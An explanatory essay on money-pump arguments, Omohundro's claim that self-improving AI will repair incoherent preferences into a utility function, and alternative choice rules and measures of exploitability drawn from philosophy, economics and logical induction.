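# Choice rules that block money pumps without a utility function

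## Money pumps and the argument that a capable agent will repair its preferences

A money pump is a series of offers, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists have argued since the 1950s that preferences which allow this must be irrational. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the idea to AI in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). He argued that a capable AI system whose preferences expose it to such losses would notice them and change itself until it maximized expected utility, which roughly means choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average value on a single scale. If he is right, an AI system's initial preferences may be a poor guide to how it eventually chooses. But his forecast assumes that an agent must change its preferences to stop losing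 money, when it might only have to change which offers it accepts.

### How the pump runs

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic in 1955 who is offered three contracts by a dean: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic decides by title when two salaries are close, and so prefers A to B and B to C. But the $1,000 difference between A and C is large enough for the academic to decide by salary, and so prefer C to A. None of these preferences looks foolish alone, but together they form a circle, and philosophers call such preferences cyclic. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so the academic pays $60 to get back to the original offer.

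The same money pump works on any agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose the agent starts with A and $100, and pays $1 whenever someone offers to swap what it holds for something it prefers.

| Offer | Why the agent accepts | What it then holds |
|---|---|---|
| C for A, plus $1 | It prefers C to A | C and $99 |
| B for C, plus $1 | It prefers B to C | B and $98 |
| A for B, plus $1 | It prefers A to B | A and $97 |

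At every step the agent got something it preferred, and now it is back at A with $3 less. Philosophers call A with less money a souring of A, written A−. A souring of an option is just like it but certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about. The agent prefers A to A−, so it is worse off by its own standards. After another round it has $94. If its preferences stay the same as the money runs out, it has A and $1 after 33 rounds, and the hundredth trade leaves it with C and no money.

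A money pump requires more than cyclic preferences. The agent must be willing to pay something for what it prefers. Gustafsson states this as the principle that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y. If $1 is too much, the trader can ask for a cent, and only at the last swap of each round. The agent must also choose myopically, judging each offer as if it were the only choice it would ever make. This myopia is part of how the agent chooses and is separate from its preferences.

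### Preferential gaps and the four axioms

Cyclic preferences violate the standard theory, and so do incomplete ones. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange regards them as exactly equal, so adding a penny to the apple makes them prefer it. Someone with a preferential gap neither prefers one fruit nor is indifferent, because the two are too different to rank, and adding the penny need not create a preference. Gustafsson uses this insensitivity to small changes to distinguish a gap from indifference, since the two would otherwise be the same in practice.

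An expected-utility maximizer has neither cycles nor gaps. It ranks prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes, by the quantity

EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o),

where p(o) is the probability of outcome o under prospect X and u(o) is a number for how much the agent likes that outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s which preferences have this form. In the version that Bales (2023) uses in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, they are the ones that satisfy four axioms.

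Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A person who neither prefers an apple or an orange to the other nor is indifferent between them violates completeness.

Transitivity requires that an agent which likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. The academic's cycle breaks this rule. A coffee drinker breaks it more mildly if they can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefer three.

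Independence requires that a preference between two prospects stay the same when both are given the same chance of being replaced by some third outcome. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a coin flip for $3 million, because the flip might leave them with nothing, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance that either option is replaced by nothing, so these preferences violate independence.

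Continuity requires that, if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, violates continuity if they would not accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar.

A utility function can't represent a cycle, because the numbers would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and no number is greater than itself. It can't represent a gap either. If the apple and the orange get unequal numbers, the agent prefers one of them. If they get equal numbers, taking a penny away from the apple makes the agent prefer the orange, whereas an agent with a gap would still have no preference.

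An agent with gaps can also lose money, though less dependably. Suppose it has a gap between A and B that $1 doesn't close, and it holds A and $100. A trader offers B for A as an even swap, then offers A back for B and $1. The agent has no preference against either trade, so it may finish with A and $99. It may also keep B and lose no money. Gustafsson calls a set-up like this non-forcing, because the agent could reasonably have refused at some point. By contrast, the agent with cyclic preferences, choosing myopically, wants every trade it makes.

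### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro's own example, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It drives from Palo Alto to San Francisco, on to Berkeley and back to Palo Alto, and then it has the same reason to set off again. This is the same cycle as the trip from A to C to B to A, except that the agent loses time and energy instead of paying dollars to the dean. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online explainer from Arbital that retells the story with taxi rides, also stresses that nobody else gains the time the agent loses.

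His definition of exploitation covers both kinds of loss. In a March 2008 talk, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that a system is exploited if it "loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its ...". This definition does not require another agent to cause the loss. He counts space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work) as resources, because nearly anything an agent might want to do takes some of each.

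The argument itself, which he also made in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), can be put in five steps:

1. An agent whose preferences break the axioms has a weakness. Some series of choices, each of which it would willingly make, costs it resources and gives it nothing it values in return.
2. The weakness will do damage, either because other agents exploit it or because the agent wastes resources on its own, as the driver does.
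3. An agent that can examine its own workings will notice the weakness.
4. Having noticed the weakness, the agent will repair itself.
5. The repaired agent, having no such weakness left, behaves as an expected-utility maximizer.

He thinks adversaries speed up the process but aren't essential to it, because he expects a self-improving system to look for its weaknesses before anyone has exploited them.

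In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), Omohundro said the basic content of the expected utility theorem is that an agent that doesn't behave as if it maximizes expected utility is vulnerable to losing resources for no benefit. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern didn't prove this. Their theorem is about when a utility function can represent an agent's preferences, not whether the agent can be exploited. Thornley is right about the theorem, but the objection is less damaging to Omohundro, who told the Singularity Summit audience that he had rebuilt the older axiomatic arguments around vulnerabilities. He did so because it is hard to insist that an AI system which evolved in some complicated way must obey a list of axioms, and much easier to say that it will lose resources if it breaks them.

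The argument therefore depends on money pumps, one for each axiom. The pump for cyclic preferences was covered earlier. Gustafsson's pump for independence, with dollar amounts filled in, also works on the person described above. Suppose they hold a ticket with a two-in-three chance of winning a coin flip for $3 million, which gives them a one-in-three chance of $3 million overall. A trader announces that, if the ticket wins, they will be able to swap the coin flip for a sure $1 million. They know they would accept, since they prefer the sure million to the flip. But that would turn the ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which they like less than the original ticket. So they pay the trader a dollar now not to make the offer, though they could have kept the original ticket for free by declining the swap.

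Bales finds money pumps in the literature against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but none against agents that violate continuity. (Thornley disputes the completeness pump for AI systems.) The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to remove a risk, however small the risk becomes. That may be a poor use of a penny, but the agent gets a little safety in return, so it isn't a guaranteed loss. A person who will never risk death for a candy bar doesn't maximize expected utility, yet nobody has shown that this person has the kind of weakness Omohundro describes. So even if the rest of the argument holds, its last step is a little too strong.

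Omohundro had a separate reason for thinking that an agent must be able to compare all outcomes. He said in November 2007 that it might face a choice between any two of them and has to choose. This seems too quick, because having to pick doesn't give an agent a ranking. Someone who can't compare the apple with the orange will still take one if they must, and may take the orange today and a slightly bruised apple tomorrow. A defender of Omohundro could reply that picks like these are what let a trader move an agent from A to B and then from B to A−, which is true as long as the agent makes each pick independently of the others.

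The philosophers and Omohundro also have different purposes. Gustafsson wants to know which preferences are rational. For him, preferences that would force a loss in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, however unlikely anyone is to meet a money pump. He expressly does not claim that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. Omohundro is predicting what a machine will do, so the losses must be likely enough and large enough to give it a reason to act.

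Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013) challenge this argument in *AI prediction case study 5*. Humans break the axioms and fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks, but they generally don't lose money to the same blatant trick repeatedly. An AI system that could keep its losses similarly small would be under little pressure to become fully rational. They add that an expected-utility maximizer would not tolerate even small avoidable losses, but an agent that isn't one yet has no reason to share that attitude. Bales weighs the costs of complete immunity to money pumps against its benefits, and also doubts that advanced systems will have it.

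### Avoiding the loss without changing the preferences

Suppose the losses are real and the agent has noticed them. It then has reason to stop losing. Omohundro takes this to mean acquiring a utility function, but that step needs its own argument, because the pump depended on the agent's choice rule as well as its preferences.

A preference is a ranking of outcomes, such as C over A. A choice rule takes the agent's preferences and its situation (the offer on the table, what it has held before, what offers it expects next, who is asking) and yields a yes or a no. The academic and the driver both follow the myopic rule of accepting anything they prefer to what they have. Agents with the same cyclic preferences but different choice rules end up with different results from the three offers in the table. The myopic agent ends with A and $97. An agent that refuses every offer ends with A and $100.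 A third agent knows that all three offers are coming and that the trader will leave at the first refusal. It foresees that if it accepts B it will go on to accept A, which it likes less than C. So it takes the first offer, refuses the second, and ends with C and $99, which it prefers to where it started. Gustafsson has built other pumps that exploit agents with this sort of foresight.

An agent that turns down C while holding A can still prefer C to A, even if a preference is just a disposition to choose. Bales reads preferences in roughly this way, since he is interested in predicting behaviour, but the reading applies to a choice between two options taken by themselves. If the agent is offered A and C once, when it holds neither and no further choices will follow, it still takes C. The objection that the agent has stopped preferring C would have some force against a rule that kept the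 old preference from showing up in any choice.

Changing an agent's preferences to escape a money pump does not help defend cyclic preferences. Gustafsson argues that if the agent had to give up its original preferences to escape, that confirms the case against them. A choice rule is therefore an answer to Omohundro only if the agent can follow it without changing its preferences.

"Repair" in the fourth step of his argument can therefore mean two things. An agent can rewrite its preferences, or it can leave them alone and adopt a new rule about offers. The second is also self-repair, since the agent changes its decision procedure to remove a weakness, but it doesn't give the agent a utility function. Omohundro qualified his claim in the March 2008 talk, saying that a self-improving system will have an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".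 An agent that rewrites its preferences to break the cycle must also give up one of three it now has, as Bales points out, and the money pump doesn't determine which. Arbital concedes that nothing in the reasoning about the taxi rides shows that the passenger must prefer Berkeley to San Francisco.

Five kinds of rule might block a money pump more easily than repairing the agent's preferences would. An agent can refuse all trades, or only those that fit some suspicious pattern. It can turn down any option worse than one it gave up earlier. It can work backward from the last choice to predict what it will do at each point, and choose now based on those predictions, which philosophers call sophisticated choice. It can adopt a plan, such as keeping A, and follow it even where it would have chosen differently without the plan, which is called resolute choice. Or it can avoid trading with anyone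 in a position to run the pump.

The value of each rule depends on its residual loss, its forgone gain and its requirements. The residual loss is the most a trader can still extract for certain from an agent that follows the rule. The forgone gain is the value, by the agent's own preferences, of the good trades the rule makes it turn down. The requirements may include memory of past holdings, foresight about coming offers or information about the trader. Refusing every trade reduces the residual loss in the example to zero and requires almost nothing, but the agent misses the swap from A to C, for which it would gladly have paid $1, along with every honest bargain it is offered. Looking ahead secured that swap, but the agent had to know the whole series of offers before it answered the first. An agent comparing its options would have to weigh such drawbacks against those of rewriting its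 preferences, and it has reason to rewrite them only if the drawbacks of doing so are smaller.

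## What counts as exploitation and how to measure it

An agent can weigh the damage from a money pump against the drawbacks of preventing it only if it knows which losses count and how large they are. Money-pump arguments therefore need a narrower notion of exploitation than the everyday one. Bales notes that employers exploit workers through economic power, fraudsters exploit victims through false information, and countries get their way by threatening force. Even a perfect expected-utility maximizer would be vulnerable to all of these.

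### A certain loss between equally informed parties

In the narrow sense, a trader exploits an agent when the agent is certain to end up with something it considers worse than what it could have kept for free. The agent must also know in advance every offer it will face, and the trader must know nothing that the agent doesn't. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* sets roughly these conditions.

Requiring a loss to be certain before it counts as exploitation excludes bad luck. Bales describes a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails, so it is worth £3 on average. Someone who takes the bet and gets tails loses £4, but they were equally likely to win, so nobody has exploited them.

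The conditions about knowledge exclude losses that occur only because the trader knows more than the agent. A trader who knows that the coin is loaded can take money from anyone, however orderly their preferences, and Gustafsson points out that losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. The myopic agent that paid $3 to get back to A meets these conditions, because it would have made the same three trades even if the trader had read out all the offers beforehand.

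"By its own lights" means that the agent's preferences set the standard. This leaves a possible loophole, because an agent that ends up with A and less money could always add that it also gained the experience of trading. Gustafsson objects that if there were no limit on how finely an agent could describe outcomes, no series of choices would ever count as irrational. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to care about the difference. Someone predicting what an AI system will do can use the simpler test of whether the system actually cares. If Omohundro's driver enjoys driving around the bay, the trip has a compensating benefit and isn't a loss.

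An agent that refuses every offer forgoes the gain from swapping to C, but the trader has taken nothing from it. This distinction between a forgone gain and a loss depends on counting from what the agent held at the start, and it can seem weak. An agent that turns down a free dollar is certain to end up a dollar worse off, by its own preferences, than it could have been, and so is an agent that gives a dollar away. Omohundro's self-improving system should have equal reason to avoid both. So a rule that prevents exploitation by making the agent refuse good offers may leave it no better off.

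### Paying a penny to remove ever smaller risks

A person who won't accept any risk of death for a second candy bar comes very close to being exploitable. This person prefers one bar (B) to every gamble that gives two bars (A) with probability p and death (C) otherwise, even when p is almost 1.

Bales, following Gustafsson, argues that such a person, if holding the gamble, will pay a penny to have A for certain. They prefer two bars to one by some margin, so they also prefer A− (two bars minus a penny) to B. They prefer B to the gamble, so by transitivity they prefer A− to the gamble, whatever p is.

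Paying a penny to remove a 10% risk of death is a very good deal, but this person will pay the same penny to remove a risk of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01%, or any smaller risk. A penny for removing a 10% risk is equivalent to 10 cents for removing a certainty of death. The equivalent amount rises to $10 million when the risk is one in a billion, and to $10 billion when it is one in a trillion. An expected-utility maximizer that values money at all would stop paying at some point, because its utility function assigns a finite value to death.

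When a loss is nearly certain but not guaranteed, Bales calls it quasi-exploitation, and Gustafsson says the argument is only almost a money-pump argument. A person who pays a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death will nearly always have wasted the penny, but once in a billion times the payment will save their life.

It is also unclear whether a trader could gain much from this weakness. Bales imagines an AI system that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so would pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. If an adversary promised it an infinite benefit for £100, the system would have to consider whether the adversary was lying and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. If infinite value is at stake in everything it does, it has a strong reason not to waste £100 on an implausible promise.

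### Four ways to grade a loss

Under the strict definition, an agent that loses one cent, once, to a money pump is therefore exploitable, while an agent that pays to remove negligible risks for as long as anyone offers is not. The definition also puts an agent that can lose $2 once in the same class as an agent that can lose everything it owns.

This doesn't affect Gustafsson's argument, which requires only a forced loss of any size. He also describes a longer pump in which the agent pays over $1,000,000 for something it could have kept for free, provided that its preferences remain cyclic when the same amount of money is added to every option. Omohundro's prediction, however, does depend on the size of the loss, and few agents would rewrite their preferences to save $2. Bales suggests that a defender of the prediction could retreat to a weaker version, in which an advanced AI system only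 approximates an unexploitable agent, and does so most closely in the situations it is most likely to meet. Judging that version requires a measure of how close the approximation is.

We can measure exploitability in at least four ways: by the largest certain loss, the loss per round of trading, the loss relative to the stakes, or whether the total loss is bounded. These measures can give different results even for very simple agents. Suppose four agents have plenty of money and face the same trader every day.

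| What the agent loses | Total after 100 rounds | Ceiling on the total | Average loss per round in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 in the first round, then nothing | $3 | $3 | Zero |
| $1, then 50 cents, then 25 cents, halving each time | Just under $2 | $2 | Zero |
| $1, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a dollar, and so on | $5.19 | None | Zero |
| $1 in every round | $100 | None | $1 |

An agent's total loss can have no ceiling and still be small after many rounds. If an agent pays $1, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a dollar and so on, its total loss grows without limit, but after a million rounds it has lost only $14.39. If each payment is instead half the previous one, the total never reaches $2. An agent that loses $1 million on the first day and nothing afterwards also has a ceiling on its losses, but it loses far more than the first agent does in a million rounds.

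The largest certain loss, or residual loss, is usually the most useful measure for comparing choice rules over a limited run of offers. It is in dollars, so it can be compared directly with the value of the trades that a rule makes an agent refuse. But a $3 loss matters more to an agent with $100 than to one that trades in houses, so the loss also has to be judged relative to the stakes.

### Dividing the loss by the stakes

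Statisticians worked out how to measure exploitation in betting. A person's probabilities are incoherent if they break the rules of probability. A gambler can then make a Dutch book against that person, which is a set of bets that each look fair to them but together lose them money whatever happens. A Dutch book is the betting counterpart of a money pump.

*Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014) has a small example. Alan is 60% confident that all whales are mammals and 50% confident that not all of them are. He therefore thinks 60p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if all whales are mammals, and 50p for one that pays £1 if not all of them are. He buys both for £1.10, and exactly one pays out, so he loses 10p.

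If the tickets paid £1,000 each, Alan would lose £100, though his beliefs would be no worse. To adjust for the size of the bets, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, treat each bet as an investment by both sides and divide the certain loss by what one side puts in. Alan puts in £1.10, and the gambler puts in the other 90p of the two £1 prizes. Dividing Alan's 10p loss by his own £1.10 gives about 9%, which they call the rate of loss. Dividing by the gambler's 90p gives about 11%, the rate of profit. One could also divide by the whole £2 and get 5%.

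The choice of divisor can change which of two people seems more incoherent. In *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), the same three statisticians compare two sets of probabilities for three events, exactly one of which will happen, such as each of three horses winning a race. Ann gives each horse a 50% chance, while Ben gives them 60%, 70% and 20%. Both sets add up to 150%, so a gambler can sell either person a ticket on every horse, each paying £1 if that horse wins, for £1.50 in total. With Ben, the gambler can also choose to sell tickets on only the first two horses.

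| | Ann, three tickets | Ben, three tickets | Ben, first two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor puts in | £1.50 | £1.50 | £1.30 |
| Gambler puts in | £1.50 | £1.50 | 70p |
| Bettor's certain loss | 50p | 50p | At least 30p |
| Rate of loss | 33% | 33% | 23% |
| Rate of profit | 33% | 33% | 43% |

The gambler can't do this to Ann, who would pay £1 for any two tickets and might get it all back. Ann and Ben are equally incoherent by the rate of loss, since the most that anyone can force either of them to lose is 33%. Ben is worse by the rate of profit, because the gambler can skip the third horse, where Ben pays only 20p and the gambler has to put up 80p. The gambler earns less from Ben this way but ties up much less capital.

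This matters for Omohundro's argument, which gives an agent two reasons to repair itself: to avoid attracting adversaries and to avoid waste. The rate of profit is the better guide to the threat from adversaries, since it reflects how attractive a target the agent is. An agent concerned about waste should look at the rate of loss.

Neither rate reflects how many weaknesses an agent has. If Alan made the same mistake about a thousand unrelated subjects, a gambler selling £1 tickets could take £100 from him instead of 10p. But the stakes would also be a thousand times larger, so both rates would stay the same. An agent with a low rate can therefore still lose a large amount in total.

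### What shoppers could lose

Economists have used a similar measure on real purchases. They can't observe a shopper's preferences directly, so they infer that someone who buys one basket of goods when a cheaper one was available prefers the basket they bought.

*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives an example with two goods, which could be bread and milk. In the first week bread costs $1 and milk $2, and the shopper buys one loaf and two bottles. In the second week bread costs $2 and milk $1, and the shopper buys two loaves and one bottle. Each week the shopper spends $5 when the other basket would have cost $4. The shopper has therefore revealed a preference for each basket over the other, which is a two-step cycle. Buying the baskets in the opposite order would have cost $8 in total instead of $10, so an arbitrageur could buy them that way, sell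 them to the shopper for $10, and keep the $2.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turn this into an index by dividing the arbitrageur's profit by the shopper's spending:

MPI = Σ pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ · xₖ.

Here xₖ is the basket the shopper bought at prices pₖ, and pₖ · xₖ is its cost. The sum runs over the purchases in one cycle, and the last purchase is followed by the first. For the bread and milk, the index is (1 + 1)/(5 + 5), or 20%.

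They applied the index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993, adding up each household's purchases over four-week periods. They found at least one cycle in the purchases of 396 households, and all but one of these had a cycle with only two steps. But the potential losses were small. The average index was about 6%, or $12.80 for a household that spent the average $213 a month on food, and few households had a typical violation above 10%.

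Households also had few violations. The 26 periods form 325 pairs, and the average household was inconsistent in about three of them. On these averages, an arbitrageur who collected on every inconsistent pair would have made roughly $75 from a household over two years, out of about $5,500 that it spent on food, so the household had little incentive to change its tastes.

Some of the violations may not be real. The data contained shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less with coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors of this size could produce the violations they saw, and they could not reject the hypothesis that every household was rational. They acknowledge that their test rejects too rarely, so this result is weaker evidence than the size of the losses. Still, even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, the test rejected rationality for only about 5% of the violations.

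The index doesn't measure exploitation in the strict sense, because an arbitrageur would have had to foresee both the prices and what each household would buy. The households didn't know next month's prices. Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrageur a fictional character. A real trader who knew only what the households knew would presumably have made less.

Revealed preferences can also mislead. Lanier and colleagues describe someone who buys one unit each of two goods when each costs $1, and two units of each when each costs $2. An arbitrageur could lose $2 on this person in the first period and make $4 in the second, for a net gain of $2. But the second period might be a holiday, when the goods are worth more to the buyer. This example no longer counts as exploitation if the arbitrageur may not lose money in any period, and the index of Echenique and colleagues counts only cycles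 that meet this condition.

Lanier and colleagues also connect the size of a money pump to utility theory. For any well-behaved utility function, the shopper's waste is how much less they could have spent while getting the same total utility. The paper proves that the smallest waste under any such function equals the most that an arbitrageur could extract from the shopper's whole record. In this setting, a shopper who can lose only a little is therefore already close to maximizing a utility function, if closeness is measured by wasted money. This gives some support to the view that capable agents will end up looking like utility maximizers. But the theorem is about shoppers who buy at market prices, and it doesn't cover an agent that protects itself by turning down a trader's offers.

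An older index, introduced by the economist Sydney Afriat, measures the smallest error one would have to forgive to break a cycle at its weakest step. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases in which the shopper could have saved nothing on the first two and nearly everything on the third. Afriat's index shows practically no violation, because the slightest allowance for error breaks the cycle at one of the first two steps. The money pump index for the same cycle can be arbitrarily close to 100%. An agent thinking about self-repair would want both figures, since a cycle that could lose it a lot of money might also be very easy to break.

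Calculating the index can require a lot of computation. With 26 periods there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four purchases. In a comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that computing the mean or median index over all of a household's violations is impractical for large data sets.

### Standards for agents and traders with limited computing power

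The agent's computation is also limited, which causes trouble for the strict definition. Suppose an agent pays 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The trader has calculated the digit and knows that it isn't. The agent is certain to lose, even though both sides had the same evidence about the world and the agent could have done the calculation too. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, point out that under the classical standard for bets, a bookie can exploit a reasoner by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. A reasoner would have to know every logical truth to be safe, and no real agent does, so every real agent counts as exploitable under that standard.

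One way to handle incoherence is to measure its degree. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) propose using their rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*. Another way is to relax the standard until a computer program can meet it.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) takes the second approach, treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices. If the reasoner gives a mathematical statement a probability of 40%, anyone can buy or sell, for 40 cents, a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner revises its prices every day while a slow theorem-prover settles more and more statements. The traders are efficient computer programs, meaning that their running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

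The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader can exploit these prices, but it defines exploitation much more strictly. The possible value of the trader's holdings must grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound. A trader that risks $10 and makes $1 million, but can never make more, hasn't exploited the reasoner.

The criterion still constrains prices. If the price of a share swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a simple program could buy at 40, sell at 60 and make 20 cents each time. A reasoner that meets the criterion can't allow this, so its price for each statement must converge. By similar arguments, its probabilities obey the ordinary rules of probability in the limit.

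Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. For any trader, there are prices at which it won't trade. Their algorithm merges a growing list of traders into one large trader and sets each day's prices based on that trader's strategy, so that no trader on the list can keep profiting without limit.

Logical induction concerns beliefs. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and gets a reward between 0 and 1 after each. It also has a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward for taking it. The agent has to satisfy two conditions:

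- Its own estimates of its rewards must not be too high on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by an amount that grows without limit.

One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before each decision. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth, and the highest bidder makes the choice. It then pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of wealth. Small allowances let hypotheses with little wealth bid again later.

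Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an agent can always efficiently identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, its long-run average reward will be at least the average of those guarantees. They interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. In one of their examples, the agent can take a sure 1/2 or choose a second option that pays 1 only if the agent's program doesn't choose it. The second option looks tempting after the agent has turned it down, but it pays nothing when the agent takes it. The agent may try it from time to time, but in the long run it takes the sure 1/2 almost every time.

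This guarantee is weaker than a bound on total losses. An agent that falls short by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on would satisfy it, because its average shortfall goes to zero even though its total shortfall grows without bound. If those shortfalls were dollars paid to an efficient trader that risked nothing, the trader would exploit the agent by the standard of logical induction.

Protection also takes computing power. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that meets their conditions for every hypothesis computable within a given time limit can't itself run within that limit. It needs only slightly more time, but it must use more computing power than the strategies it guards against. Neither theory guarantees protection against a trader with more computing power than the standard allows for.

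Neither theory shows how to handle cyclic preferences. The rewards are numbers on a single scale and the shares pay out in dollars, so what the agent ultimately wants is never in question. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent also maximizes only its current reward, whatever the effect on later decisions. By this standard, an agent would do very well if it got a high reward each time it swapped for something it preferred, going from A to C to B and back to A.

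The largest concession is that the guarantees may take a very long time to apply. Garrabrant and colleagues say that theirs hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how fast they take effect, and they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit. An agent could lose heavily for its first million decisions and still meet either standard, as long as it improved later, whereas the myopic agent that started with A and $100 had no money left after a hundred trades.

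## Refusing trades and what refusal costs

A much simpler rule protects an agent from its first decision onward by having it decline every offer and keep what it has. This strategy can't fail against a money pump in the strict sense. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, an agent violates the rule against being exploited only if it pays for something it could have kept by declining all of the exploiter's offers, so an agent that always declines has a residual loss of zero. Traders who repeat a rejected offer or ask for money at the outset can exploit agents that look ahead, but they get nothing from an agent that declines everything.

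The agent is safe because it acts against its own preferences. In the running example, it would turn down C even for free.

### How common exploiters have to be

Suppose 20 traders approach the agent in a month. Nineteen are honest, and each offers something unrelated to A, B and C for $1 less than it is worth to the agent. The twentieth runs the money pump once. An agent that accepts every trade gains $19 and loses $3, so it ends the month $16 better off than an agent that refuses every trade.

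The honest offers have to be unrelated to A, B and C because gains from swaps within the cycle don't add up to an overall gain. If three honest traders who have never met each sell the agent one of the three swaps for $1, the agent sees every swap as a gain but ends up with A and $97. It can lose money this way without meeting an exploiter, much as Omohundro's driver does.

Let q be the share of traders who are exploiters, L the amount each exploiter takes, and g the gain on each honest offer. Accepting everything is worth (1 − q)g − qL per trader on average, and refusing everything is worth nothing. The two are equal when

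q = g / (g + L).

Refusing everything is the better policy only if exploiters are more common than this.

| Gain on each honest offer | Break-even share if an exploiter takes $3 | Break-even share if an exploiter takes $99 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 14% | 0.5% |
| $1 | 25% | 1% |
| $2 | 40% | 2% |
| $10 | 77% | 9% |

The right-hand column covers the case where an exploiter takes the agent around the cycle 33 times, until it has only $1 left. Refusing every trade then makes sense even if 98 traders in 100 are honest and each offers a $1 gain. If the agent could stop after one round, refusing every trade would make sense only if more than a quarter of the traders it met were exploiters.

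MacIver (2016), in *Against Dutch Book Arguments*, thinks deliberate money pumping is rare because most people who ask about an agent's preferences are neutral or want to cooperate. He says money pumps count against cyclic preferences only in the way that the possibility of being attacked counts against going outside. By this analogy, an agent that refuses every trade avoids a rare danger but also gives up trades that would benefit it.

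### Caps, spending limits, thresholds and stopping

Milder rules allow some trades. The table shows what a trader can do to an agent that starts with A and $100, pays $1 for each swap, and makes every swap its rule permits.

| Rule | What the agent ends up with |
|---|---|
| Make at most one trade | C and $99 |
| Make at most two trades | B and $98 |
| Make at most three trades | A and $97 |
| Spend at most $9 | A and $91 |
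| Stop after going around the cycle once | A and $97 |

A cap of one trade works well here, since the agent gets C for $1 and then stops trading. But a cap of two is worse than a cap of three, because it leaves the agent with B and $98 when it would rather have A and $97. Honest sales also count toward the cap. With 19 honest sellers a month, an agent limited to three trades misses at least $16 of gains. If the cap resets each month, the money pump can start again, and the agent may lose $36 a year.

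A spending limit caps how many dollars the agent can lose, however many trades it makes. The limit works even if the trader changes the prices, for example by giving away the first two swaps in each round and charging only for the third. But once the agent reaches the limit, it can't buy anything from honest sellers either.

In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2014) credits Caspar Hare with a way to limit the loss without ever refusing a trade. If the trader lets the agent name its own fee, the agent can start at $1 and halve the payment every round, keeping the total below $2. Dougherty rules this out by assuming that the trader holds the agent to its first price. Most real sellers would presumably do the same, since the agent's offer would fall to about a fifth of a cent by the tenth round.

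An agent can instead require a minimum gain from each trade. Suppose each swap is worth $3 to the agent, so that a trader could otherwise charge almost $3 a swap, or almost $9 for a round of three. If the agent requires a gain of at least $2, it will pay at most $1 a swap, but it can still lose up to $3 in every round. If it requires a gain of more than $3, it won't make the swaps even for free, and the pump stops. It then misses every honest bargain worth $3 or less, but unlike an agent that has reached a cap, it can still take larger ones.

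Thresholds can also stop a cycle at an option the agent likes less than the one it started with. Suppose the agent starts with A and $100. It would pay up to $5 to move from A to C and up to $5 to move from C to B, but only $1 to move from B back to A. With a minimum gain of $2, it will pay $3 for each of the first two swaps. It then refuses to take A back even for free, because the gain is only $1. It ends up with B and $94 instead of A and $100.

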